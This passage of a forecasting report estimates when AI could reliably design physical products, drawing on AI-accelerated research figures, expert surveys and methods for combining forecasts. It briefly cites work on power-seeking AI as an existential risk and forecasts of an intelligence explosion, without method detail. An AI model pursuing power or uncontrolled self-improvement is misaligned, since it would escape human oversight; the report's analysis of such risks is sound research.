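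The parts of product design that a computer can check resemble protein folding. Shapes, circuits and battery life can be scored exactly, and BenchCAD 2.0 could serve as the shared contest. But there is no public archive of 170,000 product designs with their test results. A farmer's problem also has many acceptable solutions, whereas each protein in the folding contest has one measured structure to compare predictions with.

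Usefulness, manufacture and durability are more like driving, because failures have many rare causes, and many of these appear only in real use. A demonstration with a chosen product reveals as little about them as a trip on a chosen road. But milestone B tolerates failure far better than driving on public roads does. A failed prototype costs about €20,000, while a driving failure can kill someone. The system also gets three attempts, and a success rate of about 97.5% is enough.

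Both precedents also give a rough rate of improvement. According to reports to the state of California, the drivers supervising Google's cars took over 0.8 times per thousand miles in 2015 and 0.09 times in 2018, so the failure rate halved about every 11 months. AlphaFold's distance from a perfect score on the hardest proteins fell from 41 points to 13 in two years, halving about every 14 months. If design failures also halved once a year, a system that now solves 50% of milestone B's problems would reach 97.5% in 4.3 years, and one that now solves 5% would take 5.2 years. But both projects eventually succeeded, and progress was much slower when measured from 1995 for self-driving cars or from 2006 for proteins.

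### Why later progress costs more

Projecting a steady rate like this assumes that each halving takes about the same work as the one before. But Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that across many industries, products and firms, research effort is rising substantially while research productivity, the progress each researcher produces, is falling sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI is reinventing the way we invent* (2019), research productivity is falling by about 6.8% a year for chips, compared with 5% for crop seeds and 5.3% for the US economy as a whole.

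At 6.8% a year, the number of researchers has to double about every ten years just to keep progress steady. If it stays constant, work that would take ten years at today's productivity takes *T* years, where

(1 − e^(−0.068*T*)) / 0.068 = 10

This gives a *T* of almost 17 years. Designing products with AI is a much younger field than chipmaking, so its productivity may fall more slowly, or even rise for a while.

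Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are more than 30 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds vastly more density than the first one did, and unsurprisingly takes more people. That is a fair criticism of the wording, but it doesn't apply to reliability, where each halving of the failure rate fixes fewer designs than the one before. Going from 50% to 75% success fixes 25 designs in every hundred, while going from 95% to 97.5% fixes two or three. The remaining failures are also harder to study. To see ten examples of a fault that affects 1% of designs, researchers have to test about 1,000 designs, which would cost €20 million with prototypes.

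### How much AI speeds up the research

AI now does some of this research itself. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The company measured these rates itself and warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over.

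The results also depend heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 29% for building environments in which models train or take tests, which is probably the most relevant figure for product design. Training and testing the abilities in the table above requires such environments, with a supply of realistic design problems and a way to score the answers. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

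Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* notes that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured. The figure is also self-reported, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

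Neither set of percentages gives the time saved. That depends on what share of the programme AI speeds up, *f*, and by how many times, *s*:

time remaining = original time × ((1 − f) + f/s)

If 60% of a ten-year programme runs ten times faster, that part shrinks from 6 years to 0.6 and the other 4 years don't change, so the whole programme takes 4.6 years. If 90% runs ten times faster, it takes 1.9 years. The table gives the shortened length of a ten-year programme.

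| Share that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.0 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

When AI already speeds up 60% of the work tenfold, making that 60% another ten times faster saves only half a year. Extending the original tenfold speedup to 90% of the work saves 2.7 years. Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law. For example, human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

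The best outside measurement comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Yet staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. If both numbers are right, the formula gives an *f* of 52%. A few months earlier, staff had reported a gain of about sixfold, which would make *f* 57%. So either the staff overestimate their gains, or AI speeds up only a little more than half of what determines progress. Experiments, for example, still have to wait for computing power, however fast somebody writes the code.

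METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Readers also can't verify most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

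Taken at face value, a speed-up of 1.9 would cut a ten-year programme to 5.3 years. If the speed-up also doubled every year starting from there, the programme would take only 2.2 years. Both calculations assume that research on product design speeds up as much as research on AI models. That is plausible for placing parts, since nearly all the work is software and AI might speed up 90% of it. Work on tolerances and manufacture involves negotiating with factories and waiting for prototypes, so 60% may be too high there.

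One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* makes the same point about clinical trials, but developing new materials is closer to product design. According to MIT Technology Review, new materials took 15 to 20 years on average to develop, and in 2019 the MIT engineer Tonio Buonassisi hoped to reduce this to two to five years. To cut 20 years to five, AI and robots would have to speed up at least 75% of the work, even if that part then took no time. This is why he and his colleagues wanted to automate as many steps of the lab work as possible, including making and testing the materials.

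### Engineering under way, or a method not yet found

The optimistic interpretation is that the remaining research is ordinary engineering that companies are already doing. Scores on checkable tasks have risen within months, and METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress. Mowshowitz concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Such AI could then work on the missing design abilities too, although it would still have to wait for factories and prototypes.

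A sceptic would reply that reliable invention needs a method nobody has found, and that agents are weakest at finding methods. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas they identified behind GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that this had begun to change by GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher said that his main idea worked well only after Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, suggested a modification, and another credited Codex with key insights. Those who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still named only people's ideas. Suggesting a change to a colleague's idea is valuable, but finding a way to train a model to recognise its own bad designs would be a much larger contribution.

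Predicting when researchers will find a missing method is hard, but precedents offer a rough starting point. CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, ran for 26 years before a system largely solved its main problem. If a discovery is equally likely at any time, and discoveries come once every 26 years on average, the median wait is 26 × ln 2, or 18 years. If more money and AI assistants make the search five times as productive, the median falls to 3.6 years, with a 15% chance that the method is still missing after ten. A rate estimated from one success is very uncertain, and choosing a problem that somebody did solve biases it upward.

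The engineering view seems more likely to be right about milestone B, since customers supply the need and much of what is missing is data. Two to five years of research is a reasonable estimate. The upper end is close to the estimate from the precedents, which assumes no help from AI, and the lower end allows for that help. For milestone C, the system must also judge which new ideas deserve a prototype, and a forecaster should allow for a sizeable chance that this takes more than ten years.

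She could narrow these ranges by giving each new model a set of its own designs, half of them with a hidden fault, and recording how often it finds and repairs the fault without a hint. If that rate rises with each release about as fast as BenchCAD scores do, ordinary engineering is probably enough. If models approach a perfect BenchCAD score but still miss faults in their own designs, or find them and don't repair them, she should move her dates later.

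## Using expert forecasts and their track record

The estimate of two to five years of research for milestone B, the reliable design of known kinds of product, is a rough judgement that a forecaster can check against other people's forecasts. The large surveys ask when AI will be able to do everything, or everything that doesn't need a body, rather than when it will be able to design products. An AI that can do every job can also do a product designer's, so the survey answers give roughly the latest date by which AI could design products, but they don't show how much earlier that might happen.

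### Forecasts about making and selling a product

At Davos in January 2024, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, described an AI that could act as an entrepreneur, project manager and inventor, and could manufacture, market and sell a product for profit. Business Insider quotes him as "pretty sure" that such abilities would exist within five years, "certainly before the end of the decade", and that they would be cheap and widely available. The World Economic Forum (2024), the meeting's organiser, summarised the same remarks as a prediction for "within the next decade". That wording moves the deadline from the end of 2029 to early 2034, so it is worth checking a forecaster's own words before using a date.

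Suleyman had proposed a test of this kind the year before. Fortune (2023) reported that he had a low opinion of the original Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, because he thought it reveals nothing about what a system can do or understand. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) suggested giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the advertising. A person would still approve various points, open the bank account and sign the contracts.

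Suleyman thought this could be "as little as two years away", which would have been July 2025. In January 2026, he was still naming it as the next big milestone to watch for, according to *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026). That doesn't quite make him wrong, because "as little as" gives only an earliest date, with no probability attached. Nina Schick, an investor and speaker on generative AI, proposed a six-month version and said in 2024 that it would be possible in three to five years, Analytics India Magazine reported. Her range is 2027 to 2029, which ends at about the same time as Suleyman's Davos deadline.

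The test measures business more than design, since an AI could pass by reselling a phone stand that someone else designed. Suppose the AI sells an item for $40 that costs $25 to make, ship and advertise. Each round of buying and selling multiplies its money by 1.6, so it needs five rounds to turn $100,000 into $1 million. At two months per round, that takes ten months, which is probably too long to pass. If the item costs $10, the money quadruples each round and two rounds are enough. The result depends mostly on the margin and on finding enough customers.

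A single pass would show little about reliability, as with any single demonstration, and the person who gives approval at various points might choose between designs, which the milestone rules forbid. Suleyman's Davos forecast sets a higher bar because the product must be new, but it doesn't specify a success rate either. It is closest to milestone A, a single success, but also requires selling the product. The forecast has three years left.

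Among the longer forecasts, GESDA estimates close to ten years for AI that can predict or act in the physical world. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on AI for self-driving cars, also estimated about a decade, but for general AI. He argued that agents did not learn on the job and were poor at using computers. He also expected reliability to improve slowly, because at Tesla each extra "nine" (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) had taken about as much work as the one before.

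Karpathy's last argument applies directly to product design, where it implies a shorter wait than it does for cars. Going from 50% to 97.5% on milestone B's problems cuts failures twentyfold, which is only 1.3 nines, or about four years of work if each nine took three years. Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that new coding agents had changed Karpathy's tone by that December, when he wrote that his profession was being "dramatically refactored". That is consistent with his earlier view, since agents could transform programming and still be unable to learn on the job.

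### Forecasts about general AI

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In that round, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part. The main question was when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined estimate was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

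They also asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 narrower tasks, none of which involved designing a physical product. The closest were assembling LEGO from instructions and installing the wiring in a house. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year. A task can therefore become feasible up to a year before any system for it exists, and two years before anyone has organised and run a test like the one for milestone B.

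In the newest survey round, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 2042. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations, got replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of the replies. The results came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before almost all of the systems described in this report existed. The organisers also think staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues used to find participants.

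The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026 from a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events in many fields). Under its definition of general AI, a system on sale must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

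The AI Futures Project, a small group that models AI progress, gives much shorter estimates. It forecasts an "automated coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved director Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the AI Futures Project (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier again. According to the title of the project's November update, listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement of AI) looks likely in 2027 after all.

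| What AI must be able to do | Who answered | When | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 1,714 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 774 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 |
| Every task, as above | AI researchers, from 1,580 in the survey | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Every occupation, as above | AI researchers, from 1,580 in the survey | December 2024 | 2098 |
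| Beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Panel of experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The same | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Be worth more to an AI company than all its human software engineers | Daniel Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | Mid-2028 |

None of these dates forecasts when AI could design products on its own. The panel's definition covers every occupation done mostly at a desk, including product design, engineering, law and accounting. A panelist who says 2050 is giving a date for the last of these occupations, and may expect AI to outperform engineers long before then. An automated coder would affect product design mainly by speeding up the software part of the research.

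Users of Metaculus, a public website that scores forecasts, predict when developers will announce the first general AI system. A single system has to pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who are trying to identify it as an AI, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve job-interview programming problems, and assemble a model car from instructions. The car is the only physical product, and someone else has already designed it, so a system could meet all four conditions without making a design decision. The forecast date may therefore be too early for milestone B.

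### How wording moves the date

In the 2023 survey, researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. The gap is still 56 years in the latest survey. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know why. They point out that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without a major disruption. Researchers asked about occupations had also just considered four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and had to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated.

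People may find it harder to imagine a machine replacing a surgeon they have met than a machine doing "every task". Similarly, an engineer might think AI will soon be able to choose components, draw cases, lay out boards and run simulations, yet still expect companies to need product designers for another forty years. Anyone who surveys engineers about autonomous design should therefore ask half of them about these individual tasks and half about the whole job, and publish both sets of answers.

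AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two sets of answers into a single estimate, partly because people have quoted the dates for tasks far more often than the later dates for occupations. If each set follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of waiting time, and both questions get equal weight, the 50% date in the 2023 survey is about 2069, which is 22 years later than the better-known date for tasks.

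Smaller changes to the question also affect the forecasts. Half of the researchers surveyed in 2023 named the years by which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The first group expected it in 17 years and the second in 34. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

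Readers can also easily overlook that the panel's median of 2050 assumes general AI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The panel's conditional chances were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so interpolating between them gives an unconditional median of about 2057. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

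Some of the panel's questions ask experts to predict what share of panelists will choose a given description of the world when the time comes, which is different from the probability that the description will be accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute had presented one such answer as an ordinary probability, and corrected its report after critics objected. The corrected version says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will consider AI progress by 2030 to have been "rapid". An expert could predict this while being almost sure that progress will be slow, if she expects about a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid anyway.

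Forecasts give earlier dates when the definition of AI is less demanding. In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought it existed already, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. In total, 66% thought it already exists or will by 2031. Yet 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must expect both the breakthrough and the resulting AI within five years. Researchers who agree that a breakthrough is needed can still disagree widely about how long it will take.

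### What past predictions got right and wrong

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985, no machine could fold a shirt or hold a sensible conversation. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had written programs that proved theorems in logic, where the rules are exact and a computer can check every step. He wrongly assumed that machines would soon be able to do the rest of human work. A forecaster who assumes from BenchCAD scores alone that AI will soon be able to design finished products risks the same mistake.

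More recent panels have instead underestimated progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster forecast was 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

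The experts' error seems to come from using the long-run trend when the recent one fitted better. They forecast a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, the average since 2019. At the more recent rate of four months, their forecast would have been over six hours. They also expected AI to first reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks in 2030, while superforecasters expected it in 2028. If GPT-6 Astra's curve has the same shape as Mythos Preview's, its reported 40-hour horizon at 50% implies nearly eight hours at 80%, in September 2026. Measurements at that length are uncertain, but the experts' date may be three or four years too late.

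The AI Impacts surveys show a similar drift. The forecast date for machines that can do every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. Good forecasts should be about as likely to move later as earlier, because they should already include any change that people can see coming. The drift is not uniform, however, since researchers in 2023 gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of 18 narrower tasks that both surveys covered.

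Some forecasters have done better. The AI Futures Project collected volunteers' predictions for 2025 before the year ended, and its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the results. The median predictions were about right on benchmark scores, too low on the companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. These volunteers expected AI to outdo people at every cognitive task by 2030, decades earlier than the expert panel did. Their accuracy on benchmarks gives some support to their longer-range views, but it covers only one year and is far from a test of their forecast for 2030.

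Famous individuals have a poorer record. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026. Only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In the four that failed, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be obsolete, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei that AI would be writing 90% of code. The site chooses the most attention-getting predictions, which are probably more extreme than most. With only five predictions, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

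The successful prediction was about an exam with a marking scheme, and three of the four failures were about jobs. Amodei's prediction was also closer than it looks, since his company reported in 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code. His date was still too early, and his error was larger for companies that don't build AI. These results fit the panels' errors on benchmarks. In recent years, AI has tended to pass tests sooner than most experts expected, and to take over whole jobs later than AI company leaders expected. Autonomous design resembles both tests and jobs, because a program can score a circuit, but the product has to be manufactured and used by customers before anyone can tell whether it is good.

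### How much weight to give each source

People inside AI companies see models before anyone else does. OpenAI's staff knew an internal model's score on BenchCAD 2.0 before outsiders could use the model. Insiders were also closer than outside experts in estimating how much AI speeds up AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts that METR's team had not expected Anthropic's research to accelerate substantially, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's published estimate was at least 1.5 times, and METR arrived at about 1.9.

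This advantage covers what exists now and what will come out in the next few months, so insiders' forecasts deserve a lot of weight over that period. They deserve much less for a date five years away, when insiders are extrapolating like everyone else. Insiders also have products to sell and investors to impress. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and its description of such a system includes expertise in engineering. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction but finds it too vague, tries to make it testable, and explains why it probably won't come true. The prediction looks unlikely to come true for engineering, because little time is left and current systems still put clamp jaws in the wrong place.

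Researchers' views on AI progress also vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company staff may know more, or people who expect fast progress may be more likely to join those companies. A forecaster can't tell which from the interviews, so she should be wary of any sample that has only academics or only company employees.

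Surveys are most useful for showing how widely informed people disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a 2025 question about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a chance of 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less, a disagreement that a median would hide. A survey's long tail deserves some weight even when its median looks out of date, because the people in it may have thought about obstacles that the benchmarks leave out. For the median, the date of the answers matters more than the date of publication, and a median from a 2024 survey should count for little in an estimate made at the end of 2026.

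Forecasting platforms and modelling groups deserve more weight when their question has a clear criterion and will be settled soon. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, and the 2026 updates moved the date earlier again. Revising in both directions is a good sign, but it also means the latest date could easily be wrong by a couple of years. Naam objects to the group's forecasts as he does to benchmarks, though he adds that such forecasters have often been stunningly accurate.

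Agreement between sources is also weaker evidence when they share evidence. The project's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. If a forecaster gets the same date from the same horizons, she should count the two results as one piece of evidence.

The best guide to how much weight an expert's forecasts deserve would be the expert's record on questions about design itself. A forecaster could start building such records within a year. For example, she could ask an AI company employee and an academic engineer for the chance that an independently graded system will score 0.95 on BenchCAD 2.0 by mid-2027, and the chance that an outside laboratory will certify a success under milestone A by the end of that year. The usual penalty, called the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if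 the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the employee says 80% to both questions and the engineer says 30%. If a system reaches the benchmark score but no laboratory certifies a success, the employee's penalties are 0.04 and 0.64, an average of 0.34. The engineer's are 0.49 and 0.09, an average of 0.29. Two questions are far too few to show who forecasts better overall, but the pattern would suggest trusting the employee more about benchmarks and the engineer more about products.

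## Combining the estimates and updating them

Time horizons, expert surveys and estimates of the remaining research give different dates for milestone B, the reliable design of known kinds of product. A company deciding how many designers to train needs one probability for each year, so a forecaster has to combine the estimates and then revise the result as evidence comes in. The probabilities in the worked examples below are illustrative.

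### One question for every method

The forecaster can only average estimates of the same event, so she first has to convert the survey estimates for general AI into estimates for milestone B. Suppose experts give general AI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. General AI could pass milestone B, but a narrower system might pass it first. If she thinks a narrower system has a 10% chance of passing by then without general AI having arrived, the survey implies a chance of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or about 15%, for milestone B.

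Forecasters also make different assumptions about politics. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project admitted it had not made clear whether its dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown. It decided that it would now base them on the fastest technically feasible progress. Suppose the chance of milestone B by the end of 2030 is 43% on that assumption, and there is a one in four chance of a slowdown that delays it past 2030. The overall chance is then 32%.

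### Averaging the methods

Suppose that extending the trend in time horizons gives a 70% chance of milestone B by the end of 2030, the estimate of remaining research gives 30%, and the adjusted surveys give 15%. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the combined forecast is

0.4 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.2 × 15% = 43%

Repeating this for other years gives a whole distribution:

| Illustrative chance of milestone B by the end of | Weight | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 |
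|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 0.4 | 10% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Remaining research | 0.4 | 5% | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Adjusted surveys | 0.2 | 5% | 15% | 35% | 60% |
| Combined | | 7% | 43% | 71% | 86% |

If the chance rises evenly between the dates shown, the combined median is early 2032. The remaining 14% is the chance that it happens after 2045 or never.

Forecasters can weight each method by how likely its assumptions are to be about right. Epoch AI asked its staff for such weights in a 2023 review of forecasts of transformative AI. One person gave Cotra's biological anchors a weight of 0.42, and another gave them 0.83. Combining all five models in the review using the first person's weights gives about a 26% chance of transformative AI by 2050, while using the second person's weights gives about 41%.

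Fine-tuning the weights is rarely worthwhile, however. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than fifty years of research and found that equal weights are hard to beat. Weights estimated from past results also reflect chance patterns in a limited record, and AI product design has hardly any record. Equal weights would change the 43% to 38%. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that uncertainty in the forecasts themselves can easily swamp large differences caused by the weights. In this example, cutting the time-horizon figure from 70% to 40% lowers the average by 12 points.

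A forecaster should start from equal weights and depart from them only for a reason she can state. The AI Futures Project now uses three methods to forecast when AI could replace a company's programmers. It gives most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because it is clearer how large a speed-up would correspond to that milestone than how long a time horizon would. Time horizons have the same weakness for product design, since nobody knows which horizon in software corresponds to 96 working products out of 100, and this is a reason to give them a weight below 0.4.

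A forecaster should also allow for mistakes that affect all her methods. When the AI Futures Project's model gave December 2028 for an earlier programming milestone, Eli Lifland, who works there, set his own median at 2030, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. The group's new model gave a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. In August, one of his co-authors lowered these to 60% and 80%.

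### Why the spread should stay visible

Three methods that each gave 43% would produce the same average as 70%, 30% and 15%, but the forecast would be much more stable. If the forecaster dropped time horizons and kept the other two weights in proportion, her forecast would fall from 43% to 25%, while dropping the surveys instead would raise it to 50%. Anyone using the forecast needs the separate figures to see which argument matters most.

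Disagreement also widens the combined distribution. Wang and colleagues give the formula:

combined variance = average variance of the methods + average squared distance of their mean dates from the combined mean

Both averages use the weights. Suppose the methods' mean dates are 2030, 2034 and 2042, and each has a standard deviation of three years. The combined mean is 2034. The combined variance is 28.2, with 9 from the uncertainty within each method and 19.2, about two thirds, from the disagreement between methods. The combined standard deviation is therefore 5.3 years. This extra width makes the forecast too vague if each method was already well calibrated, but improves it if the methods were overconfident, as forecasts of new technology often are.

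The basic problem with averaging dates instead of probabilities is that an invention may never happen, and "never" has no date. The medians in the table above do have dates, roughly spring 2030, mid-2033 and the end of 2041, and their weighted average is late 2033. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* proves that averaging dates at every level of probability gives the same mean as averaging probabilities but always a narrower spread. The narrower spread can help, but Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, tested the method on 49 studies of expert judgement and found the results statistically inaccurate in 28.

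Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds, which gives more influence to probabilities near 0 or 1. In the example here, that gives 41% instead of 43%. The choice matters more when the probabilities are extreme. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against the practice with an example of two experts who give 1% and 10%. Their plain average is 5.5%, while averaging log odds gives 3.2%. When the methods rest on conflicting assumptions and at most one can be right, the plain average is the natural choice, because it weights each method's estimate by the chance that the method is right.

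The plain average also understates the combined evidence when forecasters hold separate pieces of it. Suppose two engineers both start with a forecast of 50%. One studies circuits and the other studies cases, and each independently finds evidence that raises her forecast to 70%. Together, their evidence justifies about 84%, but the average is still 70%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, recommend correcting for this by moving the average away from the middle. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) adds that the correction should shrink as forecasters share more information. The methods here share a lot of information, since METR's measurements influence both the trend and many experts, so the 43% is better left uncorrected.

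More elaborate corrections need data. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes one that passes the average through an adjustable curve, whose settings have to come from past forecasts and their results. Weather services have many of these, but nobody has such a record for the first machine to pass milestone B.

### Chains of conditions

Another way to estimate a probability is to list everything that has to happen and multiply the chances. Suppose reaching milestone B by the end of 2030 requires models that can detect their own faults, data from factories, accurate simulators, enough computing power and somebody to pay for the test. As with the five abilities that current systems lack, a chance of 80% for each gives 33% overall if the conditions are independent, and 80% if either all of them are met or none are.

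The truth is probably in between, because meeting one condition makes the others more likely. For example, a model that can detect its own faults would help to correct simulators and would attract money for the test. The estimate for each condition should therefore be its probability given that all the earlier ones have been met. If those probabilities are 80%, 85%, 90%, 92% and 95%, multiplying them gives a 53% chance that all five conditions are met.

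Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chances of ten conditions, including cheap robots, enough chips and no derailment by war. The estimates ranged from 16% to 95% and multiplied to 0.4%. They concede that a framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds". The geometric mean of their estimates is about 58%. If it were 80%, the product would be 11%, 27 times as high. They believe they avoided the usual errors, and they did adjust some estimates on the assumption that earlier conditions had been met, for example by raising the risk of war in a world close to transformative AI. Even so, a modest downward bias in each estimate would be enough to account for most of their result.

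*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) multiplies the probabilities of six conditions to get about a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070, and explains why this method may give estimates that are too low. People find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds about later conditions if the earlier ones came true. They are also reluctant to give any condition a very high probability, so each added condition lowers the estimate. The event may also happen even if one of the conditions fails. For example, a developer without factory data might learn about tolerances by building its own workshop. If the estimated probability is too low for every year, the median date will be too late.

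A forecaster can check a chain by rewriting it with fewer steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* did this with three conditions and again got about 5%, though its author was trying to keep the numbers consistent. By May 2022, about a year after publication, the author's estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Listing alternative routes can make an estimate too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. If five routes to milestone B each have a 20% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 67%. If all five depend on the same undiscovered method, it may be only 20%.

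Multiplying is still right when every condition is necessary and the forecaster can judge each one given the others. Under the rules for milestone B, a capable system has to exist, and independent judges have to test it and publish the result. If the system has a 60% chance of existing in time, and the test then has a 70% chance of finishing before the deadline, the forecast is 42%. Leaving out the test would make the forecast too high. A chain of conditions also helps two people who disagree see which step they disagree about.

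### Updating on new evidence

To revise a probability, the forecaster turns it into odds and multiplies:

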